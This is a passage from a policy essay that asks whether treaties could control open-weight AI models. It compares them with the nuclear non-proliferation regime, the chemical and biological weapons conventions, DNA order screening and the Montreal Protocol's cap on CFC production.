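Premise 3 is right about refusals. A treaty that required open models to refuse dangerous requests would stop casual misuse for a while, but it would fail against anyone who could fine-tune a model or download a version someone else had altered. A rule on what goes into a model before release has a better chance of lasting, at least for specialist knowledge such as dangerous biology. For hacking, the evidence so far gives little reason to expect such a rule to be very effective.

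Such a rule would need a way to check compliance. Most developers keep their training data secret, and inspectors would have to search trillions of words for data that should have been left out. Casper and colleagues discuss proof of training, a set of cryptographic methods that could let a developer show that it left out certain data without revealing the rest. Producing such proofs for a frontier model currently takes far too much computing power.

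Treaty inspectors could instead test the finished model before its release by trying to make it dangerous, as OpenAI did. They would not need to see the training data, and the rule could set a limit on ability that stays fixed as rival models improve. But a failed attack would not rule out a better one succeeding, a limitation O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiments. A treaty would therefore have to specify how much money, data and skill the testers need, and raise those amounts as attacks improve.

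Developers are far from doing this voluntarily. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, none mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only the gpt-oss report described tests of what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model. Some of the other developers may have done more than they reported. Casper and colleagues also doubt that anyone yet knows how to make models resist tampering well enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.

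One proposal is to release models in stages, giving a limited group access before the weights become public. This gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still withdraw the model, though it adds no protection to the weights. A treaty could require this delay.

Any of these rules would apply only to new models. An attacker will choose the more useful of a new model that lacks dangerous knowledge and an older one that has it. Filtering that knowledge out of new models therefore does little good at first, but helps more as the older, unfiltered models fall behind in capability.

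## Nuclear weapons: control of material after the knowledge had spread

The rules most likely to work on open models take effect before release, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. States faced a comparable difficulty with nuclear weapons. By the 1960s a good physicist could work out from published research how to build a bomb, and no treaty could withdraw that knowledge. States instead controlled plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that fuel a bomb, and the few kinds of plant that make them. Supporters of an AI treaty hope to control chips in the same way.

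### The bargain and the accounts

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). States without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology. Carl Robichaud notes in *Asterisk* that their promise to pursue disarmament had no timeline.

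Inspections are necessary because power stations and bombs use the same elements. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form (isotope) that a chain reaction needs. A typical power reactor runs on uranium with 3.5 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium usually has 90% or more. Raising the share, called enrichment, is difficult and expensive because the isotopes are so alike. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes it as the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state that wants it for bombs must extract it from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant.

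Inspectors account for both materials in a unit called the significant quantity. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the official definition as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to at least 20%). For uranium below that level, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

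These numbers determine how often inspectors visit, since a state must not be able to divert a significant quantity between two visits. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect a diversion within one month. The significant quantity is partly a political compromise, since the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore calculates that adopting this lower figure would roughly double the number of plutonium inspections, at an agency already short of money. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

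Iran's stockpile shows how the accounting works and where it stops working. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA puts the stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. It contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This fits the IAEA director's warning that it could be enough for ten bombs. Going from 60% to 90% is a short step. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant removes about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%.

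The IAEA has been unable to verify this stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. By November 2026, inspectors had gone about 17 months without a check that is due every month. Disagreement over Iran also helped to prevent a joint statement at the treaty's 2026 review conference, the third in a row to end without one. The accounts depend on a state letting inspectors in. Still, uranium does not multiply on its own, so Iran would need a working enrichment plant to add to the stockpile. This is only partly reassuring, because the IAEA does not know the exact location of one plant that Iran declared shortly before the bombing.

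### A bomb designed from public sources

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, began testing whether a small country could design a nuclear bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) describes this Nth Country Experiment from declassified files. The laboratory hired David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates, and told them to use only unclassified material to design a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The team had to communicate with its supervising committee in writing so that the experts' reactions would not give anything away.

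The physicists chose to design a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium until a chain reaction starts. A uranium bomb like the one used on Hiroshima would have taken less time, but they thought implosion had more potential and found it a more interesting problem. They finished the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Livermore then told them that their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for a truck, and the plans were detailed enough for a machine shop to follow.

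Three people could produce the design, but they had no plutonium, and making it required an industry. According to an appendix to their report, plutonium was the major expense of the whole project. To make 50 kg, or about six significant quantities, the imaginary country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium. These would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff.

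The experiment doesn't show that anyone could design a bomb. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, because these were in the top quarter of American PhDs. They also had the laboratory's computers, and they saw no way to design a hydrogen bomb without testing it. The US government still withholds most of the report, so it evidently thinks that design information is worth protecting, but secrecy alone could no longer keep a capable state from building a simple bomb.

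### Fewer nuclear states than forecasters expected

The experiment took its name from analysts' worry about which unknown "Nth" country would get the bomb next. They began writing about it after France tested a bomb in 1960, following the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (as many as 25, according to Asterisk). He was relying on a secret study in which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, predicted eight new ones by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

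Of McNamara's eight countries, only China and Israel had the bomb by that date. India tested one in 1974, South Africa built six and dismantled them in 1989, and the other four never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not among the eight, also built weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states today, only five more than in 1963. The regime did much less to limit the arsenals of states that already had nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 57,000 weapons at the end of the Cold War, and in January 2026 the world still had an estimated 12,187.

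Controls on material are only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Robichaud argues that most countries that could have built a bomb decided against it. Some had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and others feared sanctions or air strikes. Over time, most governments also came to see the bomb as something a respectable state did not want. The controls were weak at first. Exporters did not agree on a list of items that required inspections until 1974, the year of India's test, and the IAEA gained wider powers only in the 1990s, after it had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Those powers still apply only in the 140 states that have accepted them.

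The controls did keep the problem among governments. No criminal group has been able to enrich 25 kg of uranium, so only governments had to hold back, and there are fewer than 200 of them, which alliances and sanctions can influence. Open-weight models have no such barrier. Thousands of people and companies may hold complete copies of Kimi K3, and diplomacy cannot influence many of them. An AI treaty would also have less time to mature. The nuclear regime took about three decades to become strict, whereas open models now trail closed ones by months.

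### The Khan network

The worst failure of the export controls began with copied drawings. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took designs for Urenco's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes, back to Pakistan. Pakistan used the designs to build an enrichment plant and tested its first bombs in 1998. Khan also set up a network of traders and workshops in several countries that sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received drawings of a bomb.

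Some of these designs became computer files. In 2008 the Swiss government announced that it had destroyed a collection, including plans for nuclear weapons, that investigators had seized from Swiss suspects in the case. Nobody can rule out other copies, so in this respect the most sensitive nuclear information is already like the weights of an open model.

Robichaud nevertheless judges that the controls held up surprisingly well against the network. Its customers' experience mostly supports this. Iran needed about two decades after its first purchases to produce enriched uranium. Libya had the bomb drawings and a large stock of centrifuge parts, but when it gave up its programme in 2003 it had neither a bomb nor a working enrichment plant. The network spread secret knowledge and got a good deal of equipment past the export controls, but its customers still had to build and run the plants,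 which took years and gave intelligence agencies time to notice.

### The objection that AI is general-purpose and digital

Critics of the nuclear comparison think AI has no equivalent of those plants. In their AI Frontiers commentary, Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can obtain without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition, but in their view no input to AI does.

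They also stress that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can treat either activity as a warning sign. AI has no such dividing line, because the same model that helps a chemist find a drug may help someone else make a neurotoxin. This would make a treaty more expensive and its rules harder to write, but it does not show that a treaty would fail, since states could decide to accept both.

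Free copying is the more serious problem. Klyman and Piliero accept that training an advanced model, like making a bomb, takes finite physical inputs, and that a regime could aim to control who builds the most advanced models. Their doubts concern what happens after a model is built. Reactors and centrifuges are fairly easy to notice crossing a border, but very little can stop the spread of a model that its developer has released. Dobson and Selden's bomb design was useless without plutonium, whereas a finished model needs only computers. The largest models run best on dozens of data-centre chips, but many businesses own or rent those.

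Horowitz and Kahn mention another difference, which partly supports the other side. Even the oldest type of nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas an AI model's value depends on how well it performs. If so, an old model loses much of its military value as better ones appear, and rival states could tolerate old copies more easily than old bombs. But an old model could still help a terrorist make a pathogen if it is good enough for the task, even when better ones exist.

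### The reply that chips are the scarce material

Defenders of the comparison answer that the critics have matched the wrong parts. In their view, a bomb design corresponds to the algorithms used to train a model, and fissile material corresponds to chips and the training compute they provide. The algorithms spread through research papers and staff who change employers, and hardly anyone expects to contain them for long.

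In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that chips should be easier to control than nuclear-related goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, keeps a list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. This directly answers the point about cartels, though Horowitz and Kahn would reply that the concentration won't last.

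Belfield's proposed treaty, a Secure Chips Agreement, would let a country import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Each chip would first be given a unique identifier and a registry entry, and random audits would follow. As under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that accept oversight would gain access to the technology. Belfield acknowledges that the plan assumes AI progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of computing power. The case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

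An agency would also need to know what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method close to the IAEA's bookkeeping. Inspectors would estimate how much computing a data centre had done, for example from its power use, and check that the operator's declared work added up to that total. They could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them. All these methods are for rules on thousands of chips running for several months, and Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude smaller uses.

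### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Chips, unlike fissile material, do not end up in the product, a difference that both sides tend to overlook. Each bomb contains its own plutonium, so a state that wants ten bombs needs ten times as much as it would for one. A chip works on one model after another, much as a centrifuge processes successive batches of uranium. Chips are therefore more accurately compared with centrifuges and reactors. Finished weights are the closest match for enriched uranium, since both come from a long and expensive industrial process that whoever holds them can skip.

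| | Nuclear weapons | AI | What people can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Designs for bombs and centrifuges | Training algorithms | Both |
| Equipment | Reactors, centrifuges, reprocessing plants | AI chips and data centres | Neither, without advanced industry |
| Product | Plutonium, highly enriched uranium | Weights | Only the weights |

The comparison works well for training a new model. A group that stole a laboratory's training algorithms would be in Libya's position, with good instructions but not enough equipment to carry them out. A treaty that controlled the equipment could work despite a fair amount of leaked knowledge, as the nuclear regime has.

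The comparison with nuclear material fails once a model has been trained. The IAEA can check a state's enrichment plants and then count the uranium they produce, so inspectors who miss a diversion at the plant may still detect it in the count. Counting copies of a model's weights would be pointless, because a holder can make another copy without any of the equipment under inspection. An AI agency could therefore catch a violation only during training.

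The IAEA's test is whether inspectors can detect a diversion in time, and it gives a rough comparison between training a model and copying one. If a prohibited training run takes thousands of chips and several months, monthly checks could find it before it ends. No inspection schedule could detect the copying of a published model in time, because a single copy is enough to matter and copying a model the size of Kimi K3 takes three or four hours on a fast home connection.

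A treaty that relied on controlling chips would therefore also have to keep finished weights secret, at least for models that states considered too dangerous to publish. Under Belfield's plan, regulators would eventually decide which high-risk models a company could deploy, and companies would have to guard their weights, in time even against foreign intelligence services. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security, the third of which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. In 2024, however, no company met that level. The nuclear regime could survive a failure of secrecy because a thief still had years of work ahead, as Pakistan did when it set out to build an enrichment plant from Khan's stolen designs. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model the same day.

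## Chemical and biological weapons: bans on things made from ordinary materials

The nuclear regime depends on materials that few states can make, but chemical and biological weapons don't require such materials. The ingredients of poison gas also go into plastics, inks and pesticides, and dangerous microbes can grow in the kind of equipment breweries use. States still banned both kinds of weapon, in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. These treaties are a harder test of the critics' fourth premise, that past treaties worked because the thing they regulated was scarce, physical or made by few producers. Chemicals and microbes are physical, but they aren't scarce, and most countries can produce them.

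### A ban on purposes

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention defined chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than relying on a list of substances. Industry needs many of the chemicals that armies have used, and a list would miss whatever chemists invented later. The treaty text, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection agency, treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement.

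Intentions are hard to prove, so the treaty also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to suit its peaceful use, which inspectors can check in a storeroom. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency. A medical laboratory could plausibly hold a few milligrams of nerve agent, but not ten tonnes.

The criterion covers common chemicals as well as exotic ones. Chlorine, which water companies use every day, is on none of the treaty's lists, but The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a frog toxin that laboratories can also synthesise. The treaty's lists name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, but according to OPCW's *Opening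 Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), any chemical used to kill through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

A ban on AI misuse could work the same way. It would cover new models without having to list them, and it would apply equally to open models, closed models and altered copies. But testing whether a quantity is consistent with peaceful purposes would be less useful for AI. Ten tonnes of nerve agent suggest a weapons programme, but copying a model is free, so having ten thousand copies doesn't suggest that anyone plans to misuse it.

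### Declarations and inspections

To check compliance, the treaty does use lists, called schedules. They determine what a company must report and do not limit what the treaty bans. Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows how this works in Britain:

| Category | Typical use | UK organisations declaring in 2025 | Inspections in the UK, 1997–2025 |
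|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | Very few peaceful uses | 1 | 23 |
| Schedule 2, such as a mustard gas ingredient | Some industrial uses | 9 | 48 |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Often bulk industrial production | 0 | 8 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in bulk | Ordinary chemical industry | 66 | 93 |

The last row covers plants that make more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. These plants normally make harmless products but could switch to making weapons. Another 253 British organisations reported smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and the government passed these on as national totals. According to the OPCW (2026), 66 states with something to declare for 2025 did so by the deadline.

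Inspectors then visit some sites to check that the declarations are accurate. These visits are cooperative, and OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* stresses that the inspectors do not investigate. The visits are also infrequent. Over the past ten years, British makers of unlisted chemicals received 40 inspections in total, or roughly one per organisation every 19 years.

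For suspected cheating, the treaty has a much stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any member state can demand one at very short notice at any site in another member state, declared or not, and the host may not refuse. No state has ever demanded one. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent by doing so. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. Each year without a challenge also makes the first one a more serious accusation. The agency can't act on its own initiative, as its director-general told members when allegations of chemical attacks came out of Sudan's civil war.

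Inspections have not always stopped members from cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of its declared stockpile (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). The agency that runs the inspections is also short of money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch 2026) reports that it lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November, mostly because the United States had not paid in full, and planned to pause operations in December. An AI inspectorate of similar size would be cheap, since that budget is less than the cost of developing one leading AI model, but one large member could cripple it by withholding payment.

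### What a small group managed

The chemical treaty's thresholds are far too high to catch a terrorist group. The best evidence of what such a group can do comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained scientists. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) studied its weapons work in detail in *Aum Shinrikyo*. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, their evidence includes long interviews with senior members, some of them on death row.

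The Aum Shinrikyo cult first tried biological weapons, without success. In 1990 its members sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament, but they had made it so crudely that it was harmless. In 1993 they released anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood, but they had grown a strain that vets use as a vaccine. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* reports complaints about the smell and the deaths of some pets and birds, but no human injuries.

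The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. Its attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed several people. On 20 March 1995, members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo underground trains, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The toll could have been far higher, but the cult never got the factory it had built to produce sarin by the tonne working properly. Members used an impure batch they had made in a hurry, and letting it leak from plastic bags spread it poorly.

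At the launch of the study, Danzig explained the difference between the two programmes by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). An AI model can supply recipes and help find mistakes, so it might have spared Aum some of its errors, though it would have done little about the bags. It is much less clear how far written advice can replace laboratory experience.

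The chemical treaty was not yet in force at the time of the attacks, so they don't show that it failed. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* adds that negotiations had ended before the attacks and that the treaty does not specifically address terrorism. It does require every member to make chemical weapons a crime for private citizens, so police can prosecute a group like Aum before it attacks, if they find it. Treaty inspections are unlikely to reveal such a group, because inspectors look for chemicals by the tonne and the Tokyo attack took only a few litres of sarin.

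This division of labour is reasonable for chemical weapons, because an army needs tonnes of gas and a cult with a few litres can do only limited damage. A treaty on large AI training runs would divide the work the same way, but that suits AI less well because some of the worst harms need only one copy of a model.

### A weapon that copies itself

Among weapons that a treaty already bans, pathogens are the most like model weights because they can be copied. Someone with one vial of anthrax bacteria can grow as much as they like, whereas a thief can't make more plutonium from a stolen supply. Inspectors would learn as little from counting vials as from counting copies of a model. The genetic sequences of many pathogens are also public, including the smallpox virus genome, which scientists published in the 1990s and anyone can download.

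The Biological Weapons Convention handles this problem much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, by banning microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It binds 189 states but has no inspection body, as Prior notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States each have a veto.

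The Soviet Union exploited this gap from the start. It signed the treaty in 1972 and soon set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose laboratories worked on weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and weaponised anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

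The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme in history while it was party to a treaty that banned such programmes. The treaty may even have helped, because the United States had given up its own programme and the Soviet Union could expect to have no rival. Pacific Forum complains that unpunished violations of the treaty have left a culture of impunity.

The convention has still had some effect. Few states are known to have run biological weapons programmes since 1972, and none now defends having one. Even the Soviet Union hid its programme. It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the treaty, because generals also dislike a weapon that may infect their own troops. AI would be a harder case because the systems a treaty might forbid would be extremely useful to whoever had them.

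An agreement not to publish the weights of AI models above some level of ability would be easier to police than the ban on biological weapons. A state can hide a weapons laboratory for nearly 20 years, but a company that publishes weights does so in public, so most violations would be discovered on the first day, without inspectors. The agreement would not address secret training, and discovering an anonymous leak would not undo it.

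### Horsepox, and screening DNA orders

In January 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported making live horsepox virus without a sample of it, by assembling pieces of its DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. This cost about $100,000. Horsepox is not dangerous to people, and the team wanted it for a vaccine. But it is a close relative of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980 and which officially survives in only two laboratories, one American and one Russian. Critics feared that the work brought the re-creation of smallpox closer, since the smallpox genome is also public.

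The researchers' success shows that locking up the last samples of a virus is no longer enough once its genome is public. They had worked with poxviruses for many years, so it doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. The remaining physical step is turning the published sequence into DNA, and most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies.

Many of these companies therefore screen their orders. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee checks who the customer is and why they want the material, and the company can refuse the order. The biggest suppliers agreed on common standards in 2009, at first without any law requiring it.

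The screening often fails. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the material. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers then released updates that caught most, but not all, of the rewritten toxins. A laboratory can also buy a small machine to make DNA itself instead of ordering it from a supplier.

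Even so, screening matters for open models because it can stop misuse even when no one controls the model. Someone who gets a dangerous design from a fine-tuned copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro must still obtain the DNA. *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), places screening alongside rules for AI models and biological data, followed by plans to detect an outbreak, trace its source and limit the damage. Developers can also filter dangerous biology out of a new model's training data. If an attacker must get past all of these measures, no single one has to be reliable. But this defence is specific to biology and would not stop a hacker, who needs no supplier of physical parts.

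Screening DNA orders is also a rough model for controlling chips, because weights are useless without chips to run them, just as a genome is useless without a machine to make the DNA. Chips are a better chokepoint in one respect, since a model needs them every time it runs, whereas a laboratory with a live virus can grow more without going back to the supplier. But chip use is harder to monitor. A DNA company reads the customer's order, while a company that rents out chips usually doesn't know what the customer's model is doing, and no supplier is watching a customer who owns the chips.

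### Whether such a ban would work for AI

In August 2026, after American researchers had used AI to design new viruses that infect only bacteria, calls grew for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. Lewis (2026) describes these calls as "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

Most of Lewis's argument is about politics. American and Soviet leaders agreed on arms control because the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them, and Lewis sees no comparable shared fear of AI. China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and an agreement without China would have limited value. China might also use talks to slow American progress. Including more countries would make a deal less likely, so Lewis would keep the United Nations out of the early stages. Lewis would rather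 ask what existing agreements need, starting with the Biological Weapons Convention.

Lewis also doubts that anyone could check a ban on biological weapons without restricting ordinary industry, and cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, which followed a misreading of satellite images and soil samples. The Americans suspected the factory of making nerve gas ingredients rather than germs, but the example still supports the argument. Lewis thinks AI changes little, because biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use". Aum's experience supports only the second claim, since the cult had money and scientists and still failed to make a working biological weapon. Lewis also understates past use by mentioning only attacks on a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and anthrax letters killed five people in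 the United States in 2001.

The political argument is stronger, though it describes a situation that could change. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, from September 2026, urged the two presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons at once. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants layered defences in place before the danger is beyond doubt, which would mean not waiting for the crisis that Lewis considers necessary. Pacific Forum suggests that open models could bring governments together because they put every state at risk. That is plausible, since neither Washington nor Beijing gains when a terrorist downloads a model. President Trump also showed some interest in a 2025 UN speech, when he proposed an AI system for verifying the biological convention. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, thought the convention's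 members should pursue the proposal.

The best evidence for the view that a purpose-based ban can cope with AI is the definition itself. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) conclude in *The INTENT Framework* that the biological convention's focus on intent makes it "resilient and future-proof". They are right that the ban covers AI-designed pathogens as it does any others. But this partly supports Lewis, because a new treaty that merely repeated the ban would add nothing, and verification would still be missing.

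A ban on purposes also leaves a gap that matters more for AI than for chemicals. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro for writing software, so it would comply with any rule about intentions, even if someone else later used a copy for something terrible. To cover the publisher, a treaty would have to regulate what the model can do. Under an example rule from Baker and colleagues, developers would have to test how much a new frontier model increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely. Developers of an open model would have to run the test before publishing it.

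Inspectors would then need to confirm that the developer had tested the same model it trained. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. That would give an AI treaty better verification than the biological convention has had in half a century, provided the regulated computing stays in data centres.

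## Ozone-depleting chemicals: few producers and many users

Unlike nerve gas and plague bacteria, which few people ever owned, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were in millions of households. These gases cooled refrigerators, propelled the contents of spray cans and filled the bubbles in insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and states agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

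In the United States alone, more than $128 billion worth of installed equipment relied on CFCs, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). No inspectorate could have visited all of it, but the Montreal Protocol still worked. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that the world had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

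### A cap on production

In *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a study for the US Department of Energy, McDonald (1989) explains that users were too widely dispersed to monitor, so negotiators regulated each country's production, consumption and trade instead. Less than 2% of the chemicals escaped during production, and nearly all the rest escaped when people used, tested or threw away equipment. The treaty still controlled production because so few companies were involved in it.

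The amended text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines "consumption" as production plus imports minus exports, so a family with an old refrigerator consumes nothing in this sense. The treaty excludes chemicals already inside a finished product and doesn't count recycled chemicals as production. Owners could keep, repair and refill their equipment.

The producers were easy to find. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) counts fewer than half a dozen major ones. The largest, the American company DuPont, had more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The United States and the European Community made 81% of reported production of the two main CFCs in 1986, according to figures from McDonald that exclude non-reporting countries such as the Soviet Union and China. American regulators could set limits for each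 company. The Code of Federal Regulations lists a baseline allowance of 32,054,283 kg of CFC-11 for DuPont and 22,683,833 kg for its rival Allied-Signal. The users ranged from small repair shops to large electronics manufacturers, and Falkner (2005) judges in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that they were too diverse to coordinate their activities.

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the original control clause, countries had to hold CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Members could tighten this schedule by a decision that bound all of them after six months, without ratifying a new treaty. They did so repeatedly, and in 1992 they moved the end of production in developed countries forward to the close of 1995.

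The table compares the limits for developed countries with American production of the five main CFCs, both as percentages of the 1986 level. The production figures use tonnages from the UN Environment Programme's *US Production of Group I CFCs*. The limits exclude small allowances for essential uses and for supplying developing countries.

| Year | Limit in the 1987 treaty | Limit after tightening | US production |
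|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 1992 | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| 1994 | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 1998 | 80%, then 50% from July | 0% | 0.1% |

Production at first fell much faster than the limits required, partly because users switched sooner than DuPont had expected. Electronics manufacturers, for instance, moved to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. By 1992 CFCs were scarce and their price was rising, according to the trade report *Supplies tight for CFC-11 and -12*. Higher prices gave even the smallest repair shops, which no inspector ever visited, a reason to use less.

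### Why countries and companies agreed

A cap on production would have achieved little if the factories had moved to countries outside the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* therefore required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Import bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, were to follow. Members also had to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-members. A non-member that could show it was obeying the limits was eligible for an exemption from the import bans, so the rule gave countries a reason to comply even if they didn't join. According to UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991), the countries that had joined by May 1991 accounted for 93% of world consumption in 1986, so a country that stayed out risked losing access to most of the world market.

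Poorer countries objected that they had not caused the problem, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs. The treaty gave most of them ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out at first. McDonald thought they were waiting to see what help they would get. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for the switch to other chemicals. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members. The money and the trade bans arrived within months of each other, so it is hard to say which did more to persuade countries to join.

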